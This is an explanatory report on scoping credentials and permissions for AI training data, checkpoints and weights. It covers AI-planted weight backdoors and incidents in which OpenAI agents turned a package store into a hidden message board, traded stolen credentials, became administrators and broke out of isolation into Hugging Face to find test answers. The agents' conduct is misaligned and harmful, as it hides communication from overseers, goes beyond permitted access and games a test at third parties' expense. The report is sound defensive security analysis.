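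These figures come from recorded sessions, and an agent acting freely might behave differently. Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the edit. On 88 command-line tasks without the trigger, the larger model solved 41 before the edit and 37 after it, a drop that a developer could easily attribute to chance. Inspecting the weights worked better. A detector built by an AI agent caught 32 of 35 altered files and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, but it has been tested only on this family of edits.

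According to Zeng and colleagues, the main concern for developers of private models is employees with write access to the weights before deployment. Such an employee may not need much expertise. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five general-purpose AI models plain-language instructions to edit the weights of three small networks. Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three, and it changed only 0.02% of the weights in a language model with half a billion. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) reports that another AI model planted backdoors in three small open models at an average cost of $1.74 a run. Both studies used small targets and narrow tasks, and Wang and colleagues assumed write access. If the results carry over to large models, write permission will be one of the few real obstacles left to such an attack.

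Developers can't count on later training to remove a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors persisted through standard safety training, and notes that security researchers have not agreed on a practical defence that works at scale.

Even under the laboratory's matrix, three principals besides the release service can affect W indirectly: the training job through the checkpoints, Ben through the datasets, and Ana through the code she chooses.

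### Checkpoints that run code

A checkpoint can do damage before anyone runs the model. Pickle, a widely used Python format, stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and a program that loads the file follows those instructions. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) explains that an attacker can put arbitrary code in such a file. In its example, a developer loads a model and loses every file on the machine.

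Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model file from a backdoor in the weights. Malware scanners can look for malicious code, but a backdoor is behaviour the model has learned and contains no such code. Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 recent, popular repositories on Hugging Face and found pickle-based model files in 929 of them. Of the 8,859 files with a valid result from Hugging Face's own scanner, 21 were labelled "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution".

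Unsafe formats undermine narrow permissions because code in a file runs with the permissions of whichever program loads the file. Suppose a thief has the training job's credential, which permits four pairs: reading D1, D2 and C, and writing C. If the laboratory uses pickle, a malicious checkpoint in C could run code inside the release service, which can write to W. That code could put a malicious file in W, which could then run code inside the inference server, which can read W. The thief would then have six pairs instead of four, without breaking any access rule. Safetensors prevents this because the format holds only the numbers and a description of them, but it doesn't protect against altered weights.

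### Deletion and ransom

Someone with this credential can delete files without knowing anything about machine learning. The damage depends on what else survives. If somebody deletes C during a run, the training machines still hold recent copies in memory and on their own disks, so the loss may be small if Ana notices in time. Once the run has ended and the machines have moved on to other work, deleting both C and W could mean repeating the whole run. Ben could ask the hospital group for D2 again, but he might not be able to rebuild D1 exactly, because some of the web pages may no longer exist.

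An intruder who wants a ransom can read each object, overwrite it with an encrypted version and demand payment for the key. A rule that forbids deletion but permits overwriting does not prevent this. At the peak write speed in CoreWeave's test, overwriting all of Llama 3 405B's weights would take about 15 seconds. An intruder who keeps a copy can also threaten to publish it, and a backup does not protect against that.

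RAND recommends regularly backing up the weights in secure locations and regularly checking that nobody has changed them. The checks are needed because a backup made after an unnoticed change will contain that change. A backup also gives little protection if the credential that can change the weights can write to the backup too, which is one reason to keep old versions that ordinary credentials cannot delete.

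### Counting the exposure

If a thief steals an unrestricted credential from the inference server, all eight pairs are exposed. If the credential has only the permission in the matrix, the only exposed pair is reading W, the release weights. Their theft is arguably the largest loss of the eight, so the restriction reduces the harm by less than seven-eighths. The narrow credential protects the medical records and the checkpoints, and it prevents the thief from altering or deleting anything. It cannot stop the thief from reading W, because the server needs that permission to do its job.

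The number of credentials also matters. Suppose that each one has a chance *p* of compromise in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a given credential stays safe is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* stay safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each credential independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year (an illustrative figure, not a measured one), the chance that at least one of 400 credentials is compromised that year is about 87%. With 10 credentials, it is about 5%.

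A laboratory with 400 principals can't remove 390 of them, but it can limit what their credentials can access. If the other 10 keep full read and write access, the chance that a thief obtains at least one credential is still 87%, but the chance of obtaining one with full access falls to 5%.

Real credentials are not independent. Two hundred of them may sit in the same configuration file, or one flaw in a login server may expose them all. In the extreme case, where all 400 are compromised together or not at all, the chance of any compromise in a year is only 0.5%, but all 400 would be lost. The expected number lost is still two a year, the same as if they were independent. Shared causes thus tend to make the formula overstate the chance of any compromise, and the formula does not show how large one might be. Shared causes can also defeat the narrowing of the other 390 credentials if the 10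 unrestricted ones are in the same file. An intruder who has one credential will often use it to look for more, which raises *p* for the rest.

### Shared credentials and lost attribution

An unrestricted credential is convenient to share because it works for every task. If all seven principals use the same key, every entry in the store's log will list the same principal.

If Ana then discovers that somebody has altered a checkpoint, the log is of little help, because a long training run writes thousands of checkpoints to shared storage and a hostile write would look like any of them. With separate identities, a write to C from anything but the training job would stand out, even if every identity were unrestricted. A hostile write made with the training job's key would still look like a normal one, but investigators would know which key to investigate and which machines held it.

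Sharing a key between programs also makes it harder to respond to an intrusion. Cancelling the shared key stops training, evaluation and the service to users at once, rather than just one program. The laboratory therefore has a strong reason to delay until it is sure there is an intruder, who keeps access in the meantime.

Separate credentials do not identify people with certainty. If a thief uses Ben's key, the log will show Ben's name. A laboratory that treats that entry as proof may accuse the wrong person, so it needs other evidence, such as the address the request came from.

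### Would stronger authentication be enough?

Better authentication prevents many attacks, though it may not remove the need to restrict permissions. Hardware security keys defeat most phishing, in which a fake login page collects the victim's password. Certificates for users or programs stop the impersonation that AUTH_SYS allows. A token tied to a particular device is useless to a thief who has copied only its text.

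These measures reduce *p*. If *p* fell tenfold, to 0.05%, the yearly chance of losing at least one of 400 unrestricted credentials would fall from 87% to 18%. If the laboratory also restricted all but 10 of the credentials, the chance of losing an unrestricted one would fall to 0.5%.

But *p* only measures how often credentials are compromised, and a lot of harm comes from correctly identified principals, such as insiders. With an unrestricted credential, Ben could copy W on his last day at work. The permissions in the matrix would prevent that, but he could still poison D1 and D2 because editing them is his job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to securing their weights against insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

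A correctly authenticated program can still make harmful requests. An evaluation job that has loaded a malicious checkpoint still runs on the right machine with the right key, so authentication will correctly confirm its identity on every request. Authentication doesn't stop ordinary mistakes either. Suppose Ana wants to clear out old checkpoints and leaves the prefix blank in her command. In an object store, a blank prefix matches every object, so an unrestricted credential would let the command delete the entire store. Under the permissions in the matrix, where her row is empty, the command would fail.

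An AI agent can cause harm in all of these ways. The coding agent may misunderstand Ana, follow an instruction hidden in a web page it reads, or have a backdoor in its own weights, and its credential is valid in each case. Zeng and colleagues observe that a backdoored agent's permissions limit what it can do, however small the edit to its weights, and they advise users to keep credentials and production systems out of its reach unless it needs them. In the matrix, the agent can read D1 and nothing else, so the worst it can do directly to the store is copy some web text. But it also writes code for Ana, and if she runs that code in the training job without checking it, the code will have the training job's permissions.

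## Incidents in which credentials allowed too much

The laboratory's coding agent can read one dataset and cannot write to anything. In the spring of 2026, real agents at OpenAI had a credential that was meant to be about as limited, but they used it for nearly two months to send each other messages.

### A package credential that could also write

OpenAI trains and tests agents in isolated computing environments, many without internet access. The agents still need software packages, the ready-made code that programs depend on, so OpenAI ran a package store inside its research network. Many workloads used the same credential for the store. In its technical report on what followed, OpenAI says the credential was for fetching packages, and a table of events there uses the term "reader credentials", but the credential also gave write access.

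On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking for it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the store as a message board. The credential was genuine and the store's rules permitted the write, so every note was an authorised request and required no software flaw.

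The agents also used the board to exchange credentials and working methods. In late June, some of them used the shared credential and exploited a flaw to become administrators of the store. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's responders to the board, but the on-call staff advised that the test run could continue. The store failed under the load on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, removed the shared credential from new workloads, and restricted the kinds of request agents could make.

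A second board appeared on 8 July, on the rebuilt store. The agents created directories and put their messages in the directory names. The store evidently still allowed this, although an agent doesn't need to create directories to fetch a package. A store may treat creating a directory and uploading a file as separate operations, in which case whoever sets the permissions has to forbid both. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the week from 7 July without payment from OpenAI, estimated that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents were involved.

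A strictly read-only credential would have prevented the May notes, but it might not have prevented all communication. OpenAI gives a hypothetical example, based on behaviour it saw in training, in which an agent writes a question into a web address that a shared index page then lists. An agent with no write permission can still leave a message this way if ordinary requests are enough to add an entry to the index.

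### 136 keys in one object

Between 8 and 13 July, agents taking a cybersecurity test exploited further flaws to reach the internet and run code inside Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions to the test. How far they got after that depended heavily on the credentials they found.

Some of these credentials belonged to ordinary users. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and posted the tokens on the message board. Any agent that read the board could then act as those users.

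The credentials inside Hugging Face's own systems were far more powerful. The company runs services on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called secrets. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) and Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* report that one secret held 136 keys. Both summarise the technical timeline that Hugging Face published in late July. A program that is allowed to read a Kubernetes secret receives everything in it, so any program that needed one of those keys also got the other 135.

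One of the stolen keys admitted machines to Hugging Face's private network. Intelliway counts 181 enrolments over the campaign, each under a random name, so the key was clearly reusable. With it, the agents could get past the network restrictions that had protected the company's source code until then.

The reach of a credential, as defined for the laboratory, counts only what the credential permits directly. This is too low if some of the objects it can read are themselves credentials. Write R(*c*) for the direct reach of credential *c*. If *c* can read credentials *c*₁ and *c*₂, its holder can end up with

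R(*c*) ∪ R(*c*₁) ∪ R(*c*₂),

plus the reach of any further credentials that those two can read, and so on.

Suppose the laboratory keeps the keys of all seven principals in one object, K, and lets the evaluation job read K to find its own key. The job's row in the matrix lists only permission to read C and K. But K also contains Ben's key, which can write both datasets; the training job's key, which can write C; the release service's key, which can write W; and the inference server's key, which can read W. Anyone who takes over the evaluation job therefore has all eight (object, operation) pairs. If each key were stored in a separate object, the job could read only its own key and would still have one pair.

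Hugging Face also had a connector, part of a tool for managing access to its clusters. Several clusters shared one connector credential, according to Hatagale and to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which adds that the credential had administrator rights. An agent read the credential and used it to list about 54 destinations.

The two companies' accounts differ on how many clusters came under the agents' control. OpenAI's report describes administrator-equivalent access to "one connected" cluster and the creation of a privileged program in another, but later refers to administrative access across "multiple" clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the intruder moved into "several internal clusters". The accounts may differ partly because of how they define control. Someone who can start a privileged program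 on a cluster controls at least one of its machines, and authors might disagree on whether that counts as administering the cluster.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* breaks the escalation into 12 steps and classifies ten as reads. In the other two, the agent created new tokens using something it had already read. Delinea sells products for managing credentials, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation, and another analyst could divide the steps differently. But the pattern fits the K example, in which read permission on one object becomes write permission on others.

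On 19 July, agents took over a machine in OpenAI's research systems, found cloud credentials, and used them to read 956 secrets from the company's central secrets service. These included master keys for the package store and credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On the same day, agents running on a different model found a stolen signing key and used it to make themselves administrators. Earlier agents had left the key in a part of the package store that anyone could read without logging in.

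### What limited the damage

An agent running on GPT-5.6 obtained narrowly scoped temporary credentials for a production machine at Hugging Face. The credentials let it read information about that machine and the program on it, but Kubernetes denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets. Other agents in the same intrusion had credentials without these limits, and they read the secrets.

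The agents also obtained a key that could write to Hugging Face's source code. One of them modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the main code. This made the automatic testing system run the agent's code. The change was never merged or released and never reached a production system, and Hugging Face checked its published packages and found them clean. A rule requiring a second person's approval before a merge limits write permission in this way, though OpenAI does not attribute the outcome to such a rule.

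An internal database had weaker protection. According to Intelliway, the agent found a static credential on a worker machine and used it to get in. A static credential stays valid until somebody changes it. OpenAI's report describes queries that returned limited results and mentions no changes to the data.

According to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents also reached five customer datasets and operational metadata. OpenAI's examples are mostly files from cybersecurity benchmarks, including private archives of 16 and 731 megabytes. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

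Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. This matters because other developers download and run the weights it stores, and Zeng and colleagues showed that a harmful edit can be tiny. But the company published that finding three days after the intrusion ended, before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The harm was probably also limited because the agents only wanted the answers to a test. An intruder who wanted to plant backdoors or collect a ransom could have used the same keys very differently.

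### What the two companies changed

According to its disclosure, Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, began replacing other secrets more widely as a precaution, and tightened the rules on which programs its clusters will admit. Replacing a key locks out whoever stole the old one, but if the new key has the same permissions and is stored in the same object as 135 others, the next thief will gain as much access as the last.

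OpenAI removed the package store from its research environment. Its plan focuses on blocking network routes, isolating programs more strictly and monitoring agents' reasoning. The report lists least privilege among the fundamentals that remain vital, but the plan has little detail on the permissions of individual credentials.

OpenAI also restricted access to the model that had carried out most of the attack. By 23 July, it had shut down all workloads using that family of models and locked down the weights. But on 29 July, it found another checkpoint from the family still in light use and shut it down. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find in their original locations, and began rekeying them. A set of checkpoints is easier to restrict before researchers have made their own copies.

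### Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs and trains models for more than 10,000 corporate customers, so its storage holds many companies' secrets and data. In its *Data Security* documentation, the company promised fine-grained access controls and least privilege in all its environments.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that somebody had used its internal credentials without authorisation. The credentials gave access to the environment variables of a limited number of customer accounts, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include keys. At first, Fireworks reported only that the intruder had reached secrets. On 9 November, it said the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets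 and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

By then there had been a second intrusion. On 23 October, attackers breached an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and run a program that exposed more customer data, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). An article carried by Claims Journal cites one person familiar with the matter as saying that tens of thousands of files were involved.

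*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's bulletin, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers. In the example laboratory these would be C. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no confirmed theft of weights by the end of 2025, and this incident may well be one. But Fireworks says the breach "impacted" the models, which could mean that the intruder opened them without copying them.

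Several customers suffered losses of their own.

- Uber told nearly 150,000 drivers that the intruder had taken personal data, including driving licence numbers, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* attributes this to the stolen internal credentials.
- Notion, which makes workplace software, lost transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant from fewer than 1% of its workspaces. Most could not be tied to an account, as Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports. They did include whatever people had typed, though, and UA.News points out that this could include passwords and keys.
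- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks an access key. The intruder obtained the key, found more credentials in the data that had been exposed, and used them to publish a malicious extension.

Cursor's case follows the same chain as K, but across two companies. Cursor controlled what its key permitted but not who could read the copy at Fireworks.

The damage was limited mainly because Fireworks does not, by default, keep the prompts and answers that pass through its ordinary model service. 杨 reports that it found no sign of a leak from that service. Notion's transcripts came from a separate analytics feature. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted its files there on 3 November, ten days after the second intrusion, too late to affect any copies the intruder had made.

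Fireworks replaced the affected credentials and service accounts, removed excess high-level privileges and tightened access to its storage. It also temporarily disabled customers' self-service uploads and downloads of some datasets. Removing the excess privileges implies that some accounts had more access than they needed, even though the company had advertised least privilege.

### Using a model without holding its weights

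The group behind the first Fireworks intrusion appears to have wanted tokens for using AI models, which it could resell. Google's security researchers call this "LLMjacking". The thief gets answers from a model at the account owner's expense, and Greig reports that the researchers have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in one day.

In April 2026, unauthorised people also used Claude Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, through a contractor's access. They used the model but did not possess its weights. In the laboratory, this would be like somebody sending questions to the inference server, which reads W to answer them. That person never receives W and has none of the eight (object, operation) pairs.

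Unlike the theft of weights, this kind of misuse ends when the developer closes the account, and until then the developer's safeguards and logs can still operate. It can be serious nonetheless, because a dangerous answer is just as dangerous to third parties however the person got it.

### Two exposures from 2023

Microsoft researchers put a signed link in a public code repository to share some image-recognition models. In June 2023, the security company Wiz discovered that the link opened the entire storage account, about 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers. The link also let anyone who had it overwrite and delete files, and was not due to expire until 2051. Wiz noted that an attacker could have reached everyone who downloaded the models by putting malicious code into the model files, which were in a pickle-based format. Microsoft cancelled the link within days of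 Wiz's report and said that no customer data had been exposed.

Later that year, another security company, Lasso, searched public code and found more than 1,600 valid Hugging Face tokens. Over 600 of them had write permission, and some could change the repositories of well-known model developers. The people who published these tokens presumably needed them for one script or project, but each write token exposed everything its account could change. The 14 tokens that OpenAI's agent found in July 2026 show that people were still leaving write access in public files.

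### What narrower permissions would have changed

The Microsoft incident is the simplest case, and narrower permissions would have prevented it. A read-only link to the folder of models would have given the researchers everything they wanted, and publishing it would have been harmless because they meant to publish the models anyway. The shared credential at OpenAI is nearly as simple a case. Without write permission, the agents could not have left notes as files in May, and later agents would not have found a message board to join. It is less clear that this would have prevented the attack in July, because the agents were persistent and good at finding flaws, and they became administrators of the rebuilt store on 13 July by a new route.

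Narrower permissions would have contained the intrusion at Hugging Face but not prevented it, because it began with flaws in a service that has to process files from strangers. If each program could have read only its own key and each cluster had used its own connector credential with limited rights, the agents would have had to find a new weakness at many of the points where they simply read another key. The same is true of the 956 secrets at OpenAI and of Fireworks' internal credentials. Some Fireworks program must be able to read a customer's secrets to run that customer's jobs, so a thief who takes over that program will get those secrets, but need not get anyone else's.

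The tokens that Lasso found also allowed too much. A fine-grained token can still be leaked in a public file, and if it can write to one popular model, the people who download that model are no safer than they would be if a broader token had leaked.

Narrower permissions at Fireworks could not have prevented the breach of its cloud provider, but they could have reduced what the development machines could read once the intruder controlled them. In the Mythos case, narrower permissions to read the stored weights would have made no difference, because the unauthorised people used the model, which the contractor's access was meant to allow. Tying that access to particular people and devices might have helped.

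## Ways of writing permission rules

The example laboratory is small enough for someone to enter its 13 permissions by hand. A laboratory with dozens of projects can't do this because its jobs start and stop all day and its training runs keep adding checkpoints. It needs rules that also cover future jobs and checkpoints.

Engineers mostly write permission rules using access control lists, roles, attributes, relationships or capabilities. The differences are easiest to see by writing the same rule in all five ways: "evaluation jobs of project P may read P's checkpoints until the project ends". In this example, P is the project behind the current training run, and its checkpoints are the series C. It has saved 500 checkpoints, runs 20 evaluation jobs, and is due to end on 31 March.

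### Access control lists

An access control list belongs to one object and lists the principals that may access it and the operations each may perform. It corresponds to the object's column in Lampson's access matrix. For project P, the laboratory gives every checkpoint a list of 20 entries: "evaluation job 1, read", "evaluation job 2, read" and so on. When a job requests a checkpoint, the store checks that checkpoint's list for the job's name with "read" beside it.

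Across 500 checkpoints, that makes 10,000 entries. If the store accepts one list for a whole prefix, 20 are enough.

Lists make it easy to find out who can read W, the release weights. Ben opens W's list, reads the names, and looks up the members of any group on it. Finding everything the training job can read is slower, because he has to search every list in the store.

The laboratory withdraws access by deleting an entry from the list, and a store that checks every request will refuse the user's next one. But an ordinary list cannot record a condition such as "until the project ends", so somebody has to remember to delete the entries when it does. Hu and colleagues note in their NIST guide that the object's owner decides on access in advance and needs a separate notification process to prompt a review. Without that process, users accumulate privileges.

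### Roles

A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator can assign to many principals. David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn proposed role-based access control in 1992, and Ravi Sandhu and colleagues set out its best-known family of models in 1996. The system stores which principals have each role and which permissions each role includes. The laboratory creates a role called "P evaluator", lets it read P's checkpoints, and assigns it to the 20 jobs. When a job makes a request, the system checks whether any of the job's roles includes the required permission.

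Sandhu's models also let users activate only some of their roles at a time. Ben could do his everyday work without activating the role that lets him edit D2, the medical data, which would limit the damage from a mistyped command.

To remove one job's access, the administrator takes away its role. When P ends, deleting the role removes everyone's access at once, but somebody still has to delete it. To find out who can read W, the administrator looks up which roles include reading W, then who has those roles.

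Roles work less well when access depends on several things at once. Suppose the laboratory grows to 40 projects, with 5 classes of data (web text, licensed data, evaluation data, checkpoints and release weights) and 4 types of job (training, evaluation, inference and release). If every combination needs its own role, the laboratory needs

40 × 5 × 4 = 800 roles.

Another project would add 20 more roles, and a sixth class of data would add 160. One more yes-or-no condition, such as whether the person who started the job has had recent privacy training, could double the total to 1,600. Hu and colleagues call this growth "role explosion".

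Needing 800 roles is close to a worst case. If all evaluation jobs in a project may read the same classes of data, one role can cover those classes, and the laboratory needs only 40 × 4 = 160 roles. It needs all 800 only if it must grant each class separately, perhaps because only some of a project's training jobs may use licensed data.

A company can also keep the number of roles small by combining roles with access lists. *Model Gateway* (Wu and Morin, 2025) describes a platform that the drug company Eli Lilly uses to manage its scientific models. The platform has only three roles: superuser, model owner and model reader. Models are private by default, and each model's owner keeps a list of its readers, so a new model needs a new list but no new role. However, superusers have full access to every model, so anyone who stole a superuser's credential would too.

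### Attributes

Attribute-based access control uses labels on principals and objects, along with circumstances such as the time. The rules compare these labels and need not name any particular job or checkpoint. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, can express the rule about P like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when {
  principal.kind == "evaluation" &&
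  resource.class == "checkpoint" &&
  principal.project == resource.project &&
  context.now < resource.project.end
};
```

A principal may read an object if the principal is an evaluation job, the object is a checkpoint, both belong to the same project, and the project has not ended. The system collects the labels and the current time, then evaluates these conditions.

The rule doesn't mention P, so it works for all 40 projects. To cover the other data classes and job types, the laboratory needs at most one table of 5 × 4 = 20 cells, shared by all projects, showing what each type of job may do with each class of data. Access also ends on time without anyone having to remove it, provided the end date is correct. An administrator can withdraw it sooner by changing the date or a label.

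Finding out who can read W is harder. Hu and colleagues warn that the owner of an object may have to simulate a request from every known principal. This is trivial for the seven principals in the example, but it takes a lot of work for thousands of short-lived jobs, and the answer may change by the hour.

The more serious drawback is that anyone who can change a label can change access without editing a permission rule. Suppose the coding agent writes the configuration files for Ana's jobs, and the system copies each job's labels from its file. The agent can then start a job labelled "evaluation" and "project P" that can read all of P's checkpoints. The agent could read another project's checkpoints by changing the project label. If somebody labels W as a checkpoint of P, all 20 evaluation jobs can read it. Moving P's end date to 2036 would give those jobs ten more years of access.

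Permission to edit labels therefore needs as much protection as permission to edit rules. According to Hu and colleagues, people requesting access must not be able to change their own clearance or alter an object's labels to influence the decision. They suggest binding labels to objects with digital signatures, which would reveal any later tampering. Signatures don't help if the signer makes a mistake or is dishonest. In the laboratory, the program that starts jobs should set their labels, using information that neither Ana nor the agent can edit.

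Attribute rules also have more points of failure. A laboratory that uses a list mainly has to trust whoever controls it, but one that uses attributes has to trust whoever writes the rules, whoever labels the jobs, whoever labels the data and whatever supplies the time. Hu and colleagues conclude that attribute rules are not right for every problem, and recommend starting with objects that an organisation already understands and documents well.

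### Relationships

Relationship-based access control stores relationships between things, such as "this checkpoint belongs to project P", and works out permissions by following those relationships. The best-known example is Google's Zanzibar, which handles permissions for Drive, Photos, YouTube and many other services. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) explains how the system works. The open-source program OpenFGA follows the same design, according to its *What is Google Zanzibar?*.

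Zanzibar stores each fact as a relation tuple of the form `object#relation@user`. The "user" can be an individual or a whole set, such as the members of a group. In slightly simplified notation, three tuples give evaluation job 17 access to checkpoint 412:

```
checkpoint:412#parent@project:P
project:P#evaluator@group:P-jobs#member
group:P-jobs#member@17
```

The laboratory records that checkpoint 412 belongs to project P, that the members of the group P-jobs are P's evaluators, and that job 17 is a member of that group. It also writes one general rule: a project's evaluators can read all of its checkpoints.

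When job 17 requests the checkpoint, the store sends Zanzibar a query: is 17 a reader of checkpoint 412?

1. Zanzibar looks for a tuple that directly names 17 as a reader of checkpoint 412. There is none.
2. It applies the general rule, which requires the checkpoint's parent. The first tuple gives project P.
3. It checks whether 17 is an evaluator of P. No tuple names 17 directly, but the second tuple names the members of P-jobs.
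4. It checks whether 17 is a member of P-jobs and finds the third tuple. The result is "yes", and the store sends the checkpoint.

Zanzibar actually tries the different branches at the same time and cancels the rest once the result is certain. Apart from general rules like the one about parents, the calculation is a short recursive formula. For a user *U* and a set of users *S*:

CHECK(*U*, *S*) is true if a tuple puts *U* in *S*, or if a tuple puts another set *S*′ in *S* and CHECK(*U*, *S*′) is true.

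Following the tuples can be slow when groups are nested several levels deep, so Google built a separate index, called Leopard, that computes these memberships in advance.

The laboratory deletes the third tuple to remove job 17's access. When P ends, it deletes the second tuple to remove all 20 jobs' access to all 500 checkpoints. Somebody has to arrange that deletion, because Zanzibar, as Google described it, has no rules based on attributes such as the date.

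Zanzibar has two operations for looking up who has access. Read returns only stored tuples, so it would return nothing for the readers of checkpoint 412, even though 20 jobs can read that checkpoint. Expand follows the connections and general rules and returns a tree of the users and groups that have access, so an auditor who wants to know who can read W needs this operation.

A tuple can grant as much access as a label. For example, anyone who can add a member to P-jobs can give that member access to every checkpoint in P.

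#### Scale and speed

Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar stored more than 2 trillion tuples, totalling nearly 100 terabytes, and kept a full copy in each of more than 30 locations. It ran on over 10,000 servers. During one week in December 2018, it handled up to 4.2 million permission checks a second. At the busiest times, half of the ordinary checks took about 3 milliseconds or less, 95% took 11 or less, and 99.9% took 93 or less. Availability was above 99.999% over three years.

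These figures are old and come from the company that built the system, but they suggest that the number of rules need not limit a laboratory. The number of requests could still be a limit. If the CoreWeave training job read its data in 4 KiB pieces, checking permissions for every piece would take more than four times as many checks a second as Zanzibar handled at its worldwide peak. A laboratory using such a service should check permissions when a job opens a file or object, rather than for every small piece it reads.

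#### Old permissions and new content

A system that keeps copies of its permissions around the world has to handle copies that are slightly out of date. Suppose an outside contractor has permission to read D2.

- At 10:00:00, Ben removes the contractor's permission.
- At 10:00:05, Ben adds new patient records to D2.
- At 10:00:06, the contractor requests D2. The request goes to a server whose copy of the permissions dates from 09:59:58, so the server allows it.

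The contractor has now read records that nobody meant to share with them. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. It's worse than a short delay in removing access to the old records, which the contractor could have read a few seconds earlier anyway.

Using the latest permissions for every check would solve the problem, but each check might have to wait for a distant data centre. Zanzibar instead uses a small token called a zookie. Just before the store saves the new records, it checks with Zanzibar whether Ben may make the change. Zanzibar uses the latest permissions for this check and returns a zookie that contains a timestamp. The store saves the zookie with the new version of D2.

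When the contractor requests that version, the store includes the zookie in its query. Zanzibar may use any copy of the permissions that is at least as recent as the zookie. The copy from 09:59:58 is too old. Any copy from 10:00:05 or later includes Ben's change, so Zanzibar refuses the request. This works only if timestamps follow the true order of events, which Google's Spanner database guarantees.

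Most checks remain fast because most content is not brand new. Checks with zookies more than ten seconds old can usually use a nearby copy, and they were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer zookies.

The zookie protects only the new version. The contractor might still be able to read the old one for a few seconds, and could keep any copy made earlier. If the store fails to save or send the zookie, Zanzibar may use older permissions even for the new version.

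### Capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object that also gives its holder permission to use the object in certain ways. The store therefore doesn't need a list of who has access. Saltzer and Schroeder compared capabilities to tickets. In some systems, the operating system keeps capabilities in protected memory, so programs can use them but can't make new ones. In others, a capability is an unguessable string or a digitally signed one.

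The word "capability" has other meanings in computing. Hu and colleagues use it for an (object, operation) pair, and Ceph uses it for a permission that the system records for each client.

For the rule about P, the program that starts evaluation jobs gives each job a signed reference that allows it to read P's checkpoints until 31 March. The store checks the signature, the object, the operation and the date. It doesn't need to identify the job.

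This makes capabilities useful for delegation. The evaluation job can pass its reference to a helper program without an administrator creating an account, and some designs let it pass on a narrower version. Capabilities also prevent what Norman Hardy in 1988 called the "confused deputy" problem. Suppose a reporting service has permission to read every file and will summarise any file Ana names. She could name a file in D2, and the service would read it using its own permission. If Ana instead had to give the service a capability for the file, she could not do this, because she has none for D2.

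The main weakness of this method is that access is hard to withdraw. If P ends a month early, the 20 references will still work until 31 March. The laboratory could change the signing key, but this would cancel every reference signed with it, including those of other projects. Or each reference could point to an entry that the laboratory can delete, but then the store would have to look up that entry for every request.

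It is also hard to find out who can read W. The laboratory can record all the capabilities it issues, but it may not know who has copies of them. Signed links have the same problem.

### How much work each model takes

The table below shows how much a person or program has to change under each permission model. It assumes that roles and capabilities can cover P's whole prefix, and that each job and checkpoint has one label for its project and another for its type or class.

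| Model | A new evaluation job starts | P saves a new checkpoint | P ends a month early |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list on each checkpoint | Add 500 entries | Add 20 entries | Delete 10,000 entries |
| One list on the prefix | Add 1 entry | Nothing | Delete 20 entries |
| Roles | Assign 1 role | Nothing | Delete 1 role |
| Attributes | Set 2 labels | Set 2 labels | Change 1 date |
| Relationships | Add 1 tuple | Add 1 tuple | Delete 1 tuple |
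| Capabilities | Issue 1 reference | Nothing | Cancel 20 references and all their copies |

For a single project, roles are at least as convenient as attributes or relationships. Attributes and relationships have an advantage when a laboratory runs many projects, because it can add another without writing new rules. A program can set the attribute labels or relationship tuples whenever it starts a job or saves a checkpoint.

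### Can a right leak?

Besides who can read W today, a laboratory may want to know whether the coding agent could ever gain permission to read it through a series of changes that the rules allow. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no general method can answer this kind of question.

Permission rules can be written as an access matrix and a set of commands that can change it. Each command tests for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes principals and objects. An example is "if Ben owns object D1, he may let another principal read it". The problem is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that did not have it before.

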